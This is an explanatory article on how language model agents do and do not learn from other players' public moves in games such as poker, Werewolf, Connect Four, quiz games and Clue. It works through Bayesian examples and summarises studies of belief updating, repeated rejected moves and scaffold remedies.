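# How well language model agents learn from other players' moves

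## What another player's move tells you

A language model agent is a language model that chooses actions in an environment over several turns. It receives a description of the situation, writes a move, receives the result and moves again. A scaffold of prompts, memory and software connects the model to the environment. Researchers often study these agents in games because the rules are fixed and, if the game is small enough, a computer can work out the best move.

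Many of these games involve private information, which only some participants can observe. A poker player sees their own hand but has to guess at the others, and most players of Werewolf, a party game of secret roles, do not know who the werewolves are. Moves, outcomes and announcements that every participant can observe are public information. Players use what they privately know to choose their public moves, so an observer who asks why a rival made a move can often infer some of the rival's private information. Agents can make the same inference when they bid against each other, divide up a job or check one another's work.

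### Three kinds of public evidence

Some public events establish a fact for every player. When a player in Connect Four tries to drop a disc into a full column, the referee rejects the move, and everyone learns that the column is full. A wrong guess in a guessing game works the same way. The other players don't need to know why the player tried the move or guess, because the rules determine what the rejection means. How long the fact stays true depends on the game. A full column in Connect Four stays full, but a square that is illegal in Othello on one turn may be legal a few turns later.

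A bet in poker is evidence about the player's card, but not proof of it. It is evidence only because the player looked at the card first and had a reason to bet, so an observer needs some idea of how that player behaves with good cards and with bad ones.

A player who passes, stays silent or stays out can also give evidence to an observer who knows what the player would have done in other circumstances. Cohen and Li (2026) give an example from economics in *Cursed Rationalizability*. The state of the world is good with probability 3/4 and bad with probability 1/4. Player 1 sees the state and gains by taking part only when it is good, so she takes part in the good state and stays out in the bad one. Player 2 must decide whether to enter without seeing the state. If player 1 takes part, player 2 gains 1 by entering. If player 1 stays out, player 2 loses 1 by entering in the good state and 5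 in the bad one.

Player 1 stays out only in the bad state, so the loss of 1 never happens. Entry is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 5 = −1/2, and player 2 should stay out. If player 2 instead knows that player 1 is absent a quarter of the time but treats the absence as unrelated to the state, player 2 values an absence at 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × (−5) = −2. Entry then seems to be worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = +1/4, so player 2 enters. An agent that neglects what others' moves reveal would be making this same error, which economists call cursed reasoning and which people are known to make often.

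### How far a bet should move a belief

Here, a belief is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to facts it cannot see. An update is the change in a belief after new evidence. Bayes' rule gives the correct update, and the resulting belief is called the posterior.

Suppose a rival is equally likely to hold a high or a low card, and bets 90% of the time with a high card and 30% of the time with a low one. Over 100 deals the rival holds a high card in 50 and bets in 45 of those. In the other 50 the rival bets 15 times. That makes 60 bets, 45 of them on a high card:

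P(high | bet) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%

An observer who ignores the bet still puts the chance that the bettor holds a high card at 50%. Suppose the observer holds a middle card, and calling wins 2 chips against a low card and loses 1 against a high card. The observer would then expect a call to gain half a chip on average. But the correct probability is 75%, so a call loses a quarter of a chip on average and folding is better.

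The rule is often easier to use with odds. The odds after an event equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the event is if the card is high divided by how probable it is if the card is low. For the bet, the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so even odds become 3 to 1. If the rival declines to bet, the ratio is 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, and the chance of a high card drops from 50% to 12.5%. Declining to bet is therefore stronger evidence here than betting. A rejected answer is the extreme case. A reliable referee never rejects a correct answer, so the odds on a rejected answer fall to zero, however plausible it looked beforehand.

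### Who knows that everyone knows

The figures of 90% and 30% come from assuming that the rival sees a card, wants to win and bets accordingly. The ability to work out what others know, believe or intend is called theory of mind. Interpreting a rejected guess requires almost none of this ability, and interpreting a bet requires some. Interpreting a move is harder when it depends on what the other player thinks everybody else knows.

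The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. When one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each can now assume that the others know too.

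Telling people the same thing privately does not have this effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had emailed them together, each could have made plans that relied on the other knowing.

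Whether players hear a fact together or separately can change what they learn from each other's inaction. Suppose two diners both have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until anyone messy has wiped their face. Both diners already knew that someone was messy. But when neither wipes at the first ring, each can reason that if their own face were clean, the other diner would have known to wipe at once. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. If the cook had whispered the sentence to each diner separately, neither could have learned anything from the other's inaction, because neither would know what the other had heard. van Ditmarsch (2025), who studies such puzzles in a formal logic of public announcements, notes that players' admissions of ignorance may be uninformative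 until there has been an initial announcement.

Philosophers disagree about how literally to take "without end", since nobody holds infinitely many beliefs. Some theorists of language stop at about three levels. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, argue that David Lewis's account of common knowledge explains what makes an event public even when an endless series of beliefs is impossible. Language model agents face a practical version of this problem. As with Betty's two emails, copying the same line into every agent's prompt doesn't tell each agent that the others received it, unless the prompt also makes that clear.

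### Four points at which an agent can fail

If an agent with a middle card calls the rival's bet when it should fold, it could have failed in any of four ways, each needing a different fix. It may not have noticed the bet. It may have noticed the bet but not inferred that the rival was now more likely to hold a high card. It may have inferred this but forgotten it a few rounds later. Or it may have held the right belief when it chose its move and still picked one that didn't fit that belief.

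*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares the internal activity of three open-weight models with their stated answers: Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, and Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B from 2025. The models played simple repeated games, an enlarged version of the small card game Kuhn poker, and The Chameleon, a word game with one impostor. The researchers trained probes, which are simple statistical readouts of a model's internal activity, to recover hidden facts such as a rival's card, and also asked the models for the same facts in words. The probes were more accurate in four of the five tasks, so a model that states a wrong belief may still have extracted the correct information.

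Llama's memory of its opponent's moves faded most for the middle rounds. In round 15 of a repeated game, the probes recovered those moves least easily from Llama's activity, and the first and latest moves most easily. The model also showed a belief-action gap, a difference between the best action given an agent's beliefs and the action it takes. In about 95% of the repeated games, the best reply to the belief that the probe decoded would have earned more than the model's actual play.

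Newer models do better, at least on what researchers can measure without access to the models' internals. Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering and stated considerably more accurate beliefs in almost all the games. GPT-5.4 mini, run without such reasoning, mostly closed the belief-action gap in games with two actions. A best reply to its own stated belief would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials in those games, compared with 28.1% in games with three actions. All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results are a better guide to where failures occur than to how often current models fail.

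### Comparing play with and without the event

An agent fails to update when it states a belief or chooses a move as if an informative public event had not happened. A direct test is to give the agent the same situation twice, once with the event and once without it, and compare the beliefs it states or the moves it chooses.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, applies this to failed moves in three board games and puzzles. The contexts match word for word except for the record of the attempt. The measure, corrective gain, is the drop in the log-probability of writing the failed move again:

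G = log P(move | context) − log P(move | context + record of the failure)

A positive G means the record made the failed move less likely, zero means it had no effect, and a negative value means it made the move more likely. G is hard to interpret because the record both reports a failure and shows the text of the move to a model that tends to copy. Gumaan therefore adds versions in which the referee's reply is a neutral "Move received" or a false "Move accepted". The earlier *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out that a model that does not read the error will show no difference between the failure message and the success message. Comparing the two therefore comes close to isolating whether the model noticed the error.

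For a bet, it is natural to compare beliefs. The observer's probability of a high card should rise from 50% before the bet to 75% after it, an increase in log-odds of log 3, or about 1.1. Sobotka and colleagues plot the change a model makes against the change Bayes' rule requires. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size, and a slope of 0 means the evidence had no effect. In the repeated games, the slope for Llama's internal beliefs started near 1 and fell below it as the rounds went on, so the model increasingly under-reacted. The slope for the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also fell, but more slowly.

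Comparing moves alone can mislead. If a successful call in the earlier example won 5 chips instead of 2, calling would be right at both 50% and 75%, so an agent that updated perfectly would make the same move either way. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) encountered this problem in *Instrumenting Failure* with three models from 2024, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo 12B. They counted how often a model's action stayed constant while the state of the game changed, across 46 combinations of model, game and opponent. In 8 of them, a near-optimal reference player never varied its own action, so staying constant there was not an error. In 10 of the remaining 38, the model never varied its action but the reference player did.

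In Leduc poker, a game where each player has one private card and all players share one card, Mistral-Nemo's action never responded to the state, but the belief it stated did change. A test of moves alone would have missed that some of the information was reaching the model. Part of the constancy came from always taking the model's single most likely reply. With a little randomness in the sampling, the number of fully constant combinations fell from 16 to 5 of the 46.

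Other evaluations use looser measures. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a benchmark built on Chinese chess, counts a rejected move as recovered if the model makes a legal one within a few interactions in the same turn. Four of the models it tested (Qwen 3.7 Max, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each recovered from at least 88% of their rejections. This is good evidence that strong 2026 models do not usually get stuck after a rejected move, although each model had only 11 to 28 rejections in one of the two settings. There was no matching run without the rejection message, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery came from the message.

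### Why a poor score does not locate the failure

A game's final result is weak evidence about any single inference, because a loss looks the same whatever caused the bad vote behind it. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) list possible causes of a bad vote in Werewolf: missing evidence, poor tracking of beliefs, an effect of the prompt, a model call that failed under heavy load, or a sensible decision to override the evidence.

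Gao and colleagues' own experiment shows that scores can be hard to interpret. They gave agents a running table of role probabilities, calculated outside the model from public events, and the villagers' side went from winning 20.5% of games to 39%. This gain is hard to attribute to better inference, because the agents' actions matched the table's top suspect only about 21% of the time. Giving the table only to the werewolves also helped the villagers more than giving it only to the villagers' side. Gao and colleagues leave the cause open, which seems right.

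A good score also doesn't show that a model has worked out what kind of opponent it faces. In one of the repeated games that Sobotka and colleagues ran, Llama 3.1 70B chose the best reply to its opponent 94% of the time in the condition where probes were worst at finding the opponent's type in the model's internal activity. The model may have been reacting only to the pattern of past moves.

### When ignoring a move is right

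The betting example assumes that the rival bets more often with high cards. If the rival bets on every hand, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer is right to stay at 50%. One opponent in the experiments by Kingston and colleagues plays this way. They score agents' stated beliefs against the posterior for a near-optimal opponent, so, as they acknowledge, an agent that correctly recognized that this opponent's bets carry no information would lose marks.

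A deceptive rival's bet is still informative if the observer knows how that rival plays. If the rival bets 30% of the time with high cards and 90% with low ones, a bet lowers the chance of a high card from 50% to 25%. But if the observer can't tell whether it faces this rival or the straightforward one, and both are equally likely, the chance of a bet is 60% with either card. The bet then gives no information about the card, so an agent whose belief stays at 50% is not making a mistake.

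Much of the talk in Werewolf is weak evidence because any player may be lying. Gao and colleagues therefore do not count every departure from their probability table as a mistake, since an agent may have good reason to override it or may be a werewolf deliberately misleading the others. They also tried forcing agents to act on the table, but rejected the change as unreliable. When there is little public evidence, a table that singles nobody out may summarise it accurately but give an agent little to act on.

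Repeated play helps observers interpret a player's moves because the player builds up a record. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) studies agents in a stag hunt, a game where players can cooperate for a larger prize or take a smaller, safe one. After each round, it checks whether each agent's public report matched what the group achieved, and keeps a count. With this count, an observer has reason to give some players' announcements more weight than others'. An observer meeting a player for the first time must rely on assumptions about how players generally behave, and a fair test of that observer must specify what those assumptions should be.

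## Guesses and moves that have already been rejected

When a referee rejects a guess, the next player should choose something else, because the rejection leaves no doubt about what was wrong, unlike a refuted suggestion in the board game Clue. An agent that repeats the rejected guess has failed to make the easiest inference from public information. Most of the evidence, though, comes from agents that repeat their own rejected moves.

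### How a record of failure can encourage repetition

Gumaan measured corrective gain in Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A negative G means that the record made the failed move more likely, and the neutral reply "Move received" splits this effect into two parts:

copying = log P(move | context + move + "Move received") − log P(move | context)

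meaning = log P(move | context + move + failure message) − log P(move | context + move + "Move received")

−G = copying + meaning

The copying part is the effect of having the move's text in the transcript without its outcome. The meaning part is the additional effect of the failure message. If models used the message to avoid the move, the meaning part would be well below zero.

Gumaan tested eight instruction-tuned models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on moves from the same set. Most of the failed moves were altered versions of correct ones, such as a disc dropped in the column next to the correct one. On average, G was −1.38 nats per token. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so the record made each token about e^1.38, or 4, times as likely. Copying accounted for 1.34 of the 1.38 nats, and the failure message for 0.04, which is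 statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The effect looks smaller when measured on whole moves. Among four candidate moves, the failed one's share rose from 24% to 35%. When the models always wrote their most likely next token, they produced the failed move in 12% of cases before the record and 23% after it.

The results also varied widely between models. The record clearly made the failed move more likely in four of the eight and clearly less likely in Llama-3.2-1B, while the other three results were uncertain. Qwen3-0.6B had by far the largest effect, with a G of −5.45, and without it the average would be only about −0.7. The message's average of 0.04 comes from effects that cancel out. The message lowered the failed move's log-probability by 0.98 nats per token in Qwen3-1.7B, as it should, but raised it by 0.82 in SmolLM2-1.7B.

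Gumaan also looked at moves that were legal but losing, such as a Connect Four move that lets the opponent win on the next turn. The referee explained the mistake, restored the position and asked again. G was −1.61 for illegal moves but −0.39 for losing moves, where the interval included zero. There were only 23 positions with losing moves, and G had opposite signs in the two games they came from (−0.84 in Connect Four and +0.23 in Sokoban), so it is hard to say whether the kind of failure matters in itself.

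### Moves the model would not have made

The result reverses for mistakes that the models were likely to make themselves. When Gumaan used failed moves that each model ranked among its own top three, G was +1.34, so the record made the models less likely to repeat them.

An analysis that Gumaan had not planned in advance suggests why. If one failed move was a nat per token more likely than another before the attempt, it was only 0.18 nats more likely after the record. The record seems to pull every failed move towards a similar probability, which raises the unlikely ones and lowers the likely ones. When models always wrote their most likely token:

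- They never produced moves that started below 1%, but after the record they produced 22% of them.
- They produced 91% of moves that started above 30%, and after the record they still repeated 38%.

Most of the effect seems to come from the text of the move. Almost any change to the context would somewhat weaken the link with the earlier probability, but when the transcript described the failure without that text, a one-nat difference shrank only to 0.75 nats.

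An agent's own errors are usually moves it already found likely, but a rival may try something the agent would never have considered. If a rival's rejected move in the transcript has the same effect as one of the agent's own, it could lead the agent to make a mistake it would not otherwise have made. Gumaan's results do not show whether this happens, because the transcripts presented every failed move as the agent's own.

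The copying seems to start early in training. Gumaan tested five public checkpoints from different stages of OLMo 2 1B's training. The base model already had a G of −0.52, and training on example answers changed this little. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, brought G to −0.12, with an interval that included zero. Between the base model and the end of DPO, the copying part fell from 0.49 to −0.23 and the meaning part rose to 0.35, so the model became less prone to copy but no better at using the failure message. These results cover one model family at one size, and the change could come from the particular preference data rather than DPO itself.

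### What a scaffold can do about it

Gumaan had SmolLM2-360M and Qwen2.5-0.5B play the three games under several remedies, with eight episodes per model, game and remedy.

| What happens after a failed move | Share of failed moves that exactly repeat an earlier one |
| --- | --- |
| The scaffold keeps the move and the failure message | 72% |
| It also tells the agent not to repeat failed moves | 71% |
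| It replaces the move with a description of the failure | 75% |
| It deletes the attempt and asks again | 94% |
| It keeps the record and blocks the failed text | 3% |

Blocking the text hardly improved play. The share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79% because the models mostly replaced one illegal move with another.

Deleting the attempt did worst because these models always wrote their most likely text, so the same context produced the same move. *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan's earlier study of tool calls and program repair, also found that deleting the failure multiplied exact repeats by 2.6.

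However, deleting a rejected answer from the context may sometimes help. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models agents whose error rate rises when a failed attempt stays in the context. A task of T steps succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^T, where ε is the chance of an error at each step. With ten steps, an error rate of 2% gives an 82% chance of success, while 14% gives only 22% (these rates are illustrative). Deletion should therefore help an agent that makes occasional random mistakes, but hurt one that makes the same mistake every time. In a game with several players, it also prevents the next player from learning from the rejected answer.

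The description worked better on the fixed set of failed moves than in play. It removed 76% of the average effect across all eight models, though it made things worse for two. For moves that a model was already likely to make, the repetition rate was 60% with the description and 38% with the full record. A scaffold designer would want to know which kind of mistake is more common before choosing the description.

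### Rejected moves by larger models

Gumaan could not test any model above 1.7 billion parameters. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* tests 12 much larger models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 from 2026, on a Chinese chess benchmark called XiangqiBench. The agents had to force checkmate against a chess engine from 119 endgame positions. In one setting they received the board and a list of legal moves after every turn, while in the restricted setting they saw the board once and then had to track it from the moves.

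In the restricted setting, rejected moves made up 33.3% of all calls in failed trials and 6.7% in successful ones. Some of this difference follows from the rules, because too many illegal moves in one turn forfeited the trial, so the difference alone doesn't show that agents lose because they get stuck on rejected moves. The prompt also contributed to the rejections. It described the standard opening position even though the first message showed an endgame, and 70.5% of the moves that the referee rejected on the first turn would have been legal only from the opening.

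Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 together made over a third of the 5,850 rejected moves in this setting and recovered from fewer than 5% of them. The other ten models recovered from about 58% of theirs, a figure calculated from the published counts.

In a follow-up with a correct prompt but no board updates or tools, the referee rejected only 3.6% of GPT-5.5's attempted moves and 6.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

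The benchmark does not count exact repeats separately from other illegal moves, so neither these low rates nor the strong models' high recovery rates show whether the copying effect has gone. The benchmark also leaves out the leading models of late 2026.

Giving an agent a list of the legal moves nearly eliminates illegal ones. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of a card game with hidden cards, Gemma-4-31B named an illegal move in 21 of 135,319 decisions, and Qwen3-30B never did. But an agent with such a list doesn't have to infer which moves are legal. The list also doesn't make the agent good at the game. Qwen3-30B scored only 50% against an opponent that chose its moves at random.

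Combining several rejections is harder than avoiding one. In Wordle, the player has six tries to find a five-letter word, and the feedback on each guess limits which letters can go where. Gürsun (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Turn LLM Agents via Behavioral Guidance*, tested GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model that does not write out extended reasoning before it answers. The agent often restated the limits correctly and then guessed a word that broke them (a belief-action gap). Showing it examples of successful games did not help, but adding a program that checked each guess did. If a guess broke a limit, the program picked a word that fitted all the feedback so far.

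### When the whole group is wrong

Sometimes a group learns that its answer is wrong but not which members should change their guesses. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies this with a game called Group Binary Search. In each round, every player submits a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players can't see each other's guesses. After each round they all get the same feedback, which is only the direction of the error in some games ("too low") and includes its exact size in others ("too low by 30"). The group has 15 rounds to find the target.

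Players who are told the exact error can work out how much the others changed their numbers. Suppose three players are told that their total is 30 too low, and each adds 30. The total rises by 90 and is now 60 too high. Each player knows that it added only 30, so the other two must have added 60 together, and everyone should make a smaller correction next time. If the feedback gives only the direction, the players learn that they overshot but not by how much.

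Maini and colleagues matched their 18 sessions, with 2 to 17 players each, to a human experiment from 2011. The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or 2025. The table gives the average number of rounds to a solution when the models were prompted to reason step by step, with unsolved games counted as 15 rounds.

| Players | Small groups (2–3), exact error | Small groups, direction only | Large groups (10–17), exact error | Large groups, direction only |
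| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 4.3 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 5.0 | 6.7 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 8.1 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 14.1 |

Knowing the exact error more than halved the number of rounds that people in small groups needed. The DeepSeek models gained much less from it, and Gemini and Llama did worse with it than without it. All four models beat the human groups in small games where they knew only the direction, so their weakness was in using the extra information.

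One reason is that the model groups overreacted. On average, human groups corrected by about 77% of the error and model groups by about 139%. A group that overshot by that much could still reach the target, because an error of 30 would become about 12 in the other direction and then about 4 or 5. The models' constant switching probably made the problem worse. People changed their numbers less often as the group got closer. In large groups with exact feedback, 19% of people kept the same number for a whole game, which no model player did in any condition. This left the other people in the group with fewer changes to adjust to.

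People also got faster from one game to the next, while the models mostly did not. This comparison is a little unfair to the models that reasoned step by step. The researchers kept these models' past guesses in the context but removed their past reasoning, so a model that had worked out a good plan could not reread it.

Mixing different models in a group did not help, and neither did prompts that encouraged agents to settle into consistent roles. Maini and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-14B for keeping its previous guess if it gave a coherent reason. The probability of staying rose from near zero to nearly 100% during training. Groups often did best at intermediate probabilities, as one would expect, since a group in which nobody moves can't correct itself. This is good evidence that excessive switching was part of the problem, but it doesn't show that the trained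 agents got better at inferring what the others were doing.

### Another player's rejected answer

Research on quiz, word-guessing and twenty-questions games appears to contain no direct test of whether a model repeats an answer that the referee has already rejected from another contestant. Several studies come close:

- In *Mastering Da Vinci Code* (2025), agents guess the values of an opponent's hidden tiles. The scaffold lists the wrong values that the agent itself has already guessed for each tile, so the agent doesn't have to remember them, and they aren't another player's guesses.
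- *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a Llama model that had to pick a word and replied with a sentence instead. When the researchers asked it to guess again, it rephrased the same sentence. This is a failure to respond to a rejection, but again of the model's own reply.
- Kotelnikova, Byzov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Teams Play What?*, gave a captain the answers of six models to a quiz question. The captain could propose a new answer but never did, even though all six were wrong on about 40% of the questions. Nobody had told the captain that any of the answers were wrong, however.

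Quizbowl would suit the missing test. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes tournaments in which people and AI agents play on the same teams, and a wrong answer bars the player's whole team from the question. An opponent who heard the wrong answer should avoid repeating it.

A controlled experiment would start by asking a model the same question many times to find out how often it gives each answer. Suppose it says A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. The researchers would then show it another contestant's attempt at A and vary what follows:

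1. The referee says that A is wrong.
2. The referee says only "Answer received".
3. The referee rejects A because the contestant ran out of time.
4. The referee says that A is wrong, but the transcript presents A as the model's own answer.

In the first case, A should fall to zero, B should rise to 60% and C to 40%. The third case tests whether the agent understands why A was rejected, because an answer that came too late may still be right. An agent that also drops A there is just avoiding anything the referee turned down. Comparing the first and fourth cases would show whether it matters who gave the answer. If copying drives repetition, who gave it should matter little, since the same text is in the transcript either way.

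The experiment should also include wrong answers that the model almost never gives, because Gumaan's results suggest that these are the ones a record could make more likely. It would need a fair number of questions. If a strong model repeated no rejected answers on 300 independent questions, researchers could be about 95% confident that its true rate of repeating them was below 1%.

Twenty questions would allow a harder version of this test. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) uses a judge model that labels a question "Repeated" if it is already in the history. This would catch an agent that repeats a rival's question, but not one that guesses a dog after a rival has asked "Is it a mammal?" and been told "No".

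## Refuted suggestions in the board game Clue

In Clue (Cluedo outside North America), players take turns asking about cards, and their rivals hear only part of each answer. The game has 21 cards: six suspects, six weapons and nine rooms. One card of each kind goes into an envelope, and the players compete to identify those three first. With six players, each holds three of the other 18 cards.

On their turn, a player suggests a suspect, a weapon and a room. If the player on the left holds any of those cards, they must secretly show one to the suggester, choosing which if they hold several. If they hold none, the next player has to answer, and so on until someone shows a card. To win, a player makes an accusation and checks it against the envelope. Each player gets only one accusation, so a wrong one ends their chance of winning.

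### What onlookers learn

| Event | What an onlooker can conclude |
| --- | --- |
| A player passes | That player holds none of the three cards |
| A player shows a card | That player holds at least one of the three |
| Every other player passes | Each of the three cards is in the envelope or in the suggester's hand |
| An accusation turns out to be wrong | At least one of the three cards is not in the envelope |

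Players who sit beyond the one who showed a card never had to answer, so their silence is not evidence.

*Clue Deduction* (Neller, Markov and colleagues, 2008) turns these rules into an exercise for computer science students. It describes a game with 147 statements such as "Mr. Green holds the Knife", one for each combination of the 21 cards and seven places (six hands and the envelope). The deductions are made by a satisfiability solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. To find out whether Green must hold the Knife, the solver adds the statement that he doesn't and checks for a contradiction. Ordinary software could therefore make these deductions long before language model agents existed.

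Onlookers also learn something about what the suggester knows. In an example from *Descriptions of game actions* (van Ditmarsch, 2001), three players each hold one of three cards: red, white and blue. If player 1 lays the red card on the table, players 2 and 3 can each work out the whole deal, but player 1 still can't tell who holds white and who holds blue. If player 1 shows the red card only to player 2, player 3 learns nothing new about the cards but knows that player 2 now knows the whole deal.

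### A worked elimination

Suppose player 1 suggests Mrs. White, the Kitchen and the Rope. Player 2 passes, and player 3 shows player 1 a card. Player 5 is watching. It holds the Kitchen, and player 4 showed it the Rope earlier.

1. Player 3 holds White, the Kitchen or the Rope.
2. Player 3 doesn't hold the Kitchen, because player 5 does.
3. Player 3 doesn't hold the Rope, because player 4 does.
4. So player 3 holds White, and White is not in the envelope.

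Player 6 doesn't know where any of the three cards are, so it can't get past the first step. But it can infer from player 2's pass that player 2 holds none of them. Two rounds later, player 2 refutes a suggestion of White, the Library and the Revolver. Player 6 holds the Library, so player 2 must have shown either White or the Revolver. The earlier pass rules out White, so player 2 holds the Revolver.

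The individual steps are simple, but keeping track of the facts is hard. Player 6 had to remember a pass for 12 turns before it became useful, and a game can produce a hundred such facts. Mistakes also spread, because later eliminations rely on earlier ones.

### When nobody can refute a suggestion

When no one refutes a suggestion, onlookers can't conclude that it is the solution, because the suggester may hold some of the named cards. The suggester knows their own hand, so they may be able to draw that conclusion. The official rules from Hasbro (2023) even recommend that players name one or two of their own cards to find out who has a particular card.

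Early in the game, an unrefuted suggestion is usually of this kind. Suppose the suggester holds one suspect, one weapon and one room, and has seen nothing else. If they name three cards that they don't hold, the chance that all three are in the envelope is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/8, or 1 in 200. If they name their own suspect and weapon and an unknown room, nobody can refute the suggestion whenever that room is in the envelope, which has a chance of 1 in 8. An onlooker who thinks the two strategies equally likely should conclude:

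P(solution | nobody refutes) = (1/200) / (1/200 + 1/8) = 1/26, or about 4%

Once the suggester has narrowed each category to two candidates, the same calculation gives 20%. An onlooker who wants to be sure can repeat the suggestion on its own turn. If nobody refutes it this time either, the original suggester holds none of the cards, so they must all be in the envelope.

The suggester's next move is also evidence. Hasbro's rules let a player accuse immediately after a suggestion, and van Ditmarsch (2006) points out in *Serious Play* that a perfectly logical player who held none of the named cards would do so if no one refuted the suggestion. If the suggester ends their turn instead, onlookers can infer that they hold at least one of those cards. But van Ditmarsch warns against relying on this with real players, who may have missed that they had won.

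### How two small models played

Ansell and Toney-Wails ran 18 text-only games of Clue in March 2026 for *How Clued up are LLMs?* (2026). Each game had six agents, three running on GPT-4o-mini (from 2024) and three on Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 2025). Six games used only the standard models. The other 12 included two agents that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on logic puzzles.

On every turn, the prompt helped the agent by listing its hand, the cards it had seen, the history of suggestions and the remaining candidates in each category. The prompt also included the rule that player 5 used above and a warning that players may hold some of the cards they name in a suggestion.

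Even so, agents found the full solution only four times, all in the six games with standard models. Accusations in those games had an average of 1.08 of the 3 cards right. This is only a little better than guessing, since a player who crossed off its own three cards and guessed among the rest would average about half a card (for example, 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/8 = 0.525).

Most of the agents' deductions were correct. In those six games, GPT-4o-mini averaged 9.9 correct deductions and 2.7 incorrect ones, and Gemini averaged 8.7 and 2.6. But an error rate of one in five hurts a player in Clue. If errors were independent, an agent making 12 or 13 deductions would finish a game without a mistake only about 5% of the time.

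The scaffold may have made these mistakes permanent. The prompt's list of unknown cards left out any card the agent had already deduced, so an agent that wrongly placed a solution card in a rival's hand might not see it listed again. This could also explain why Gemini agents sometimes declared the game impossible. If so, listing the remaining candidates in the prompt helped less than it might seem.

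The fine-tuning used 50 puzzles written for school students, with worked solutions. Afterwards, Gemini scored 82% and GPT-4o-mini 87% on puzzles held out from training. The table shows the mean number of correct cards, out of 3, in Clue.

| Model | Standard version, six games without fine-tuned agents | Standard version, 12 games with them | Fine-tuned version, same 12 games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
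| GPT-4o-mini | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.11 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Fine-tuning seems to have hurt GPT-4o-mini. It made more deductions than the standard version (13.1 correct per game, compared with 10.1), but about the same share were wrong. Fine-tuned Gemini did slightly better than standard Gemini in the same games, but worse than standard Gemini did in the other six. One plausible reason for the lack of transfer is that a logic puzzle presents all its clues at once, while Clue spreads them over many turns.

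Some of these differences come from formatting failures rather than deduction. When an agent repeatedly failed to answer in the required format, the software chose a random action for it. In the 12 games, standard Gemini averaged 8.1 formatting failures per game and the fine-tuned version averaged 3.3, which might explain the fine-tuned version's small gain. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini raised its average from 0.3 to 4.8.

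### A table of possibilities

In September 2026 the same researchers tried moving the bookkeeping from the models to software. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026), the software keeps a table for each player that marks every card "yes", "no" or "maybe" in every possible place. When a player passes, the software enters "no" for that player on each of the three suggested cards. When a player shows a card that the table's owner can't see, it records that the player holds at least one of the three. Once one candidate remains in each category, it adds a line giving the solution. The prompt includes the current table on every turn and instructs the agent to treat it as authoritative.

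Ansell and Toney-Wails used the same two models in 18 new games. No players had the table in six of the games, all six players had it in another six, and two players had it in the other six.

Without the table, accusations had an average of 0.81 of the 3 cards right, and no player found the full solution. With the table, 94.5% of players found it, and the other two players each got two cards right.

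By rounds 17 and 18, the players without the table had located, on average, nearly all of the 18 cards outside the envelope. A player who has located 17 of them has only four candidates left for the three cards in the envelope. That settles two of the three categories, so even a guess should get at least two cards right. Yet 36% of these players got none right. Some may have accused earlier, when they knew less, but the models seem to have failed mainly at combining what they had already seen.

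The 94.5% figure shows that small models can use a correct belief when they are given one. It does not mean that they got better at deduction, because the software made the deductions and, in most cases, eventually wrote the answer into the prompt. GPT-4o-mini still averaged 1.7 incorrect deductions per game when given the table, compared with 2.4 without it. Gemini's average fell from 2.4 to 0.1.

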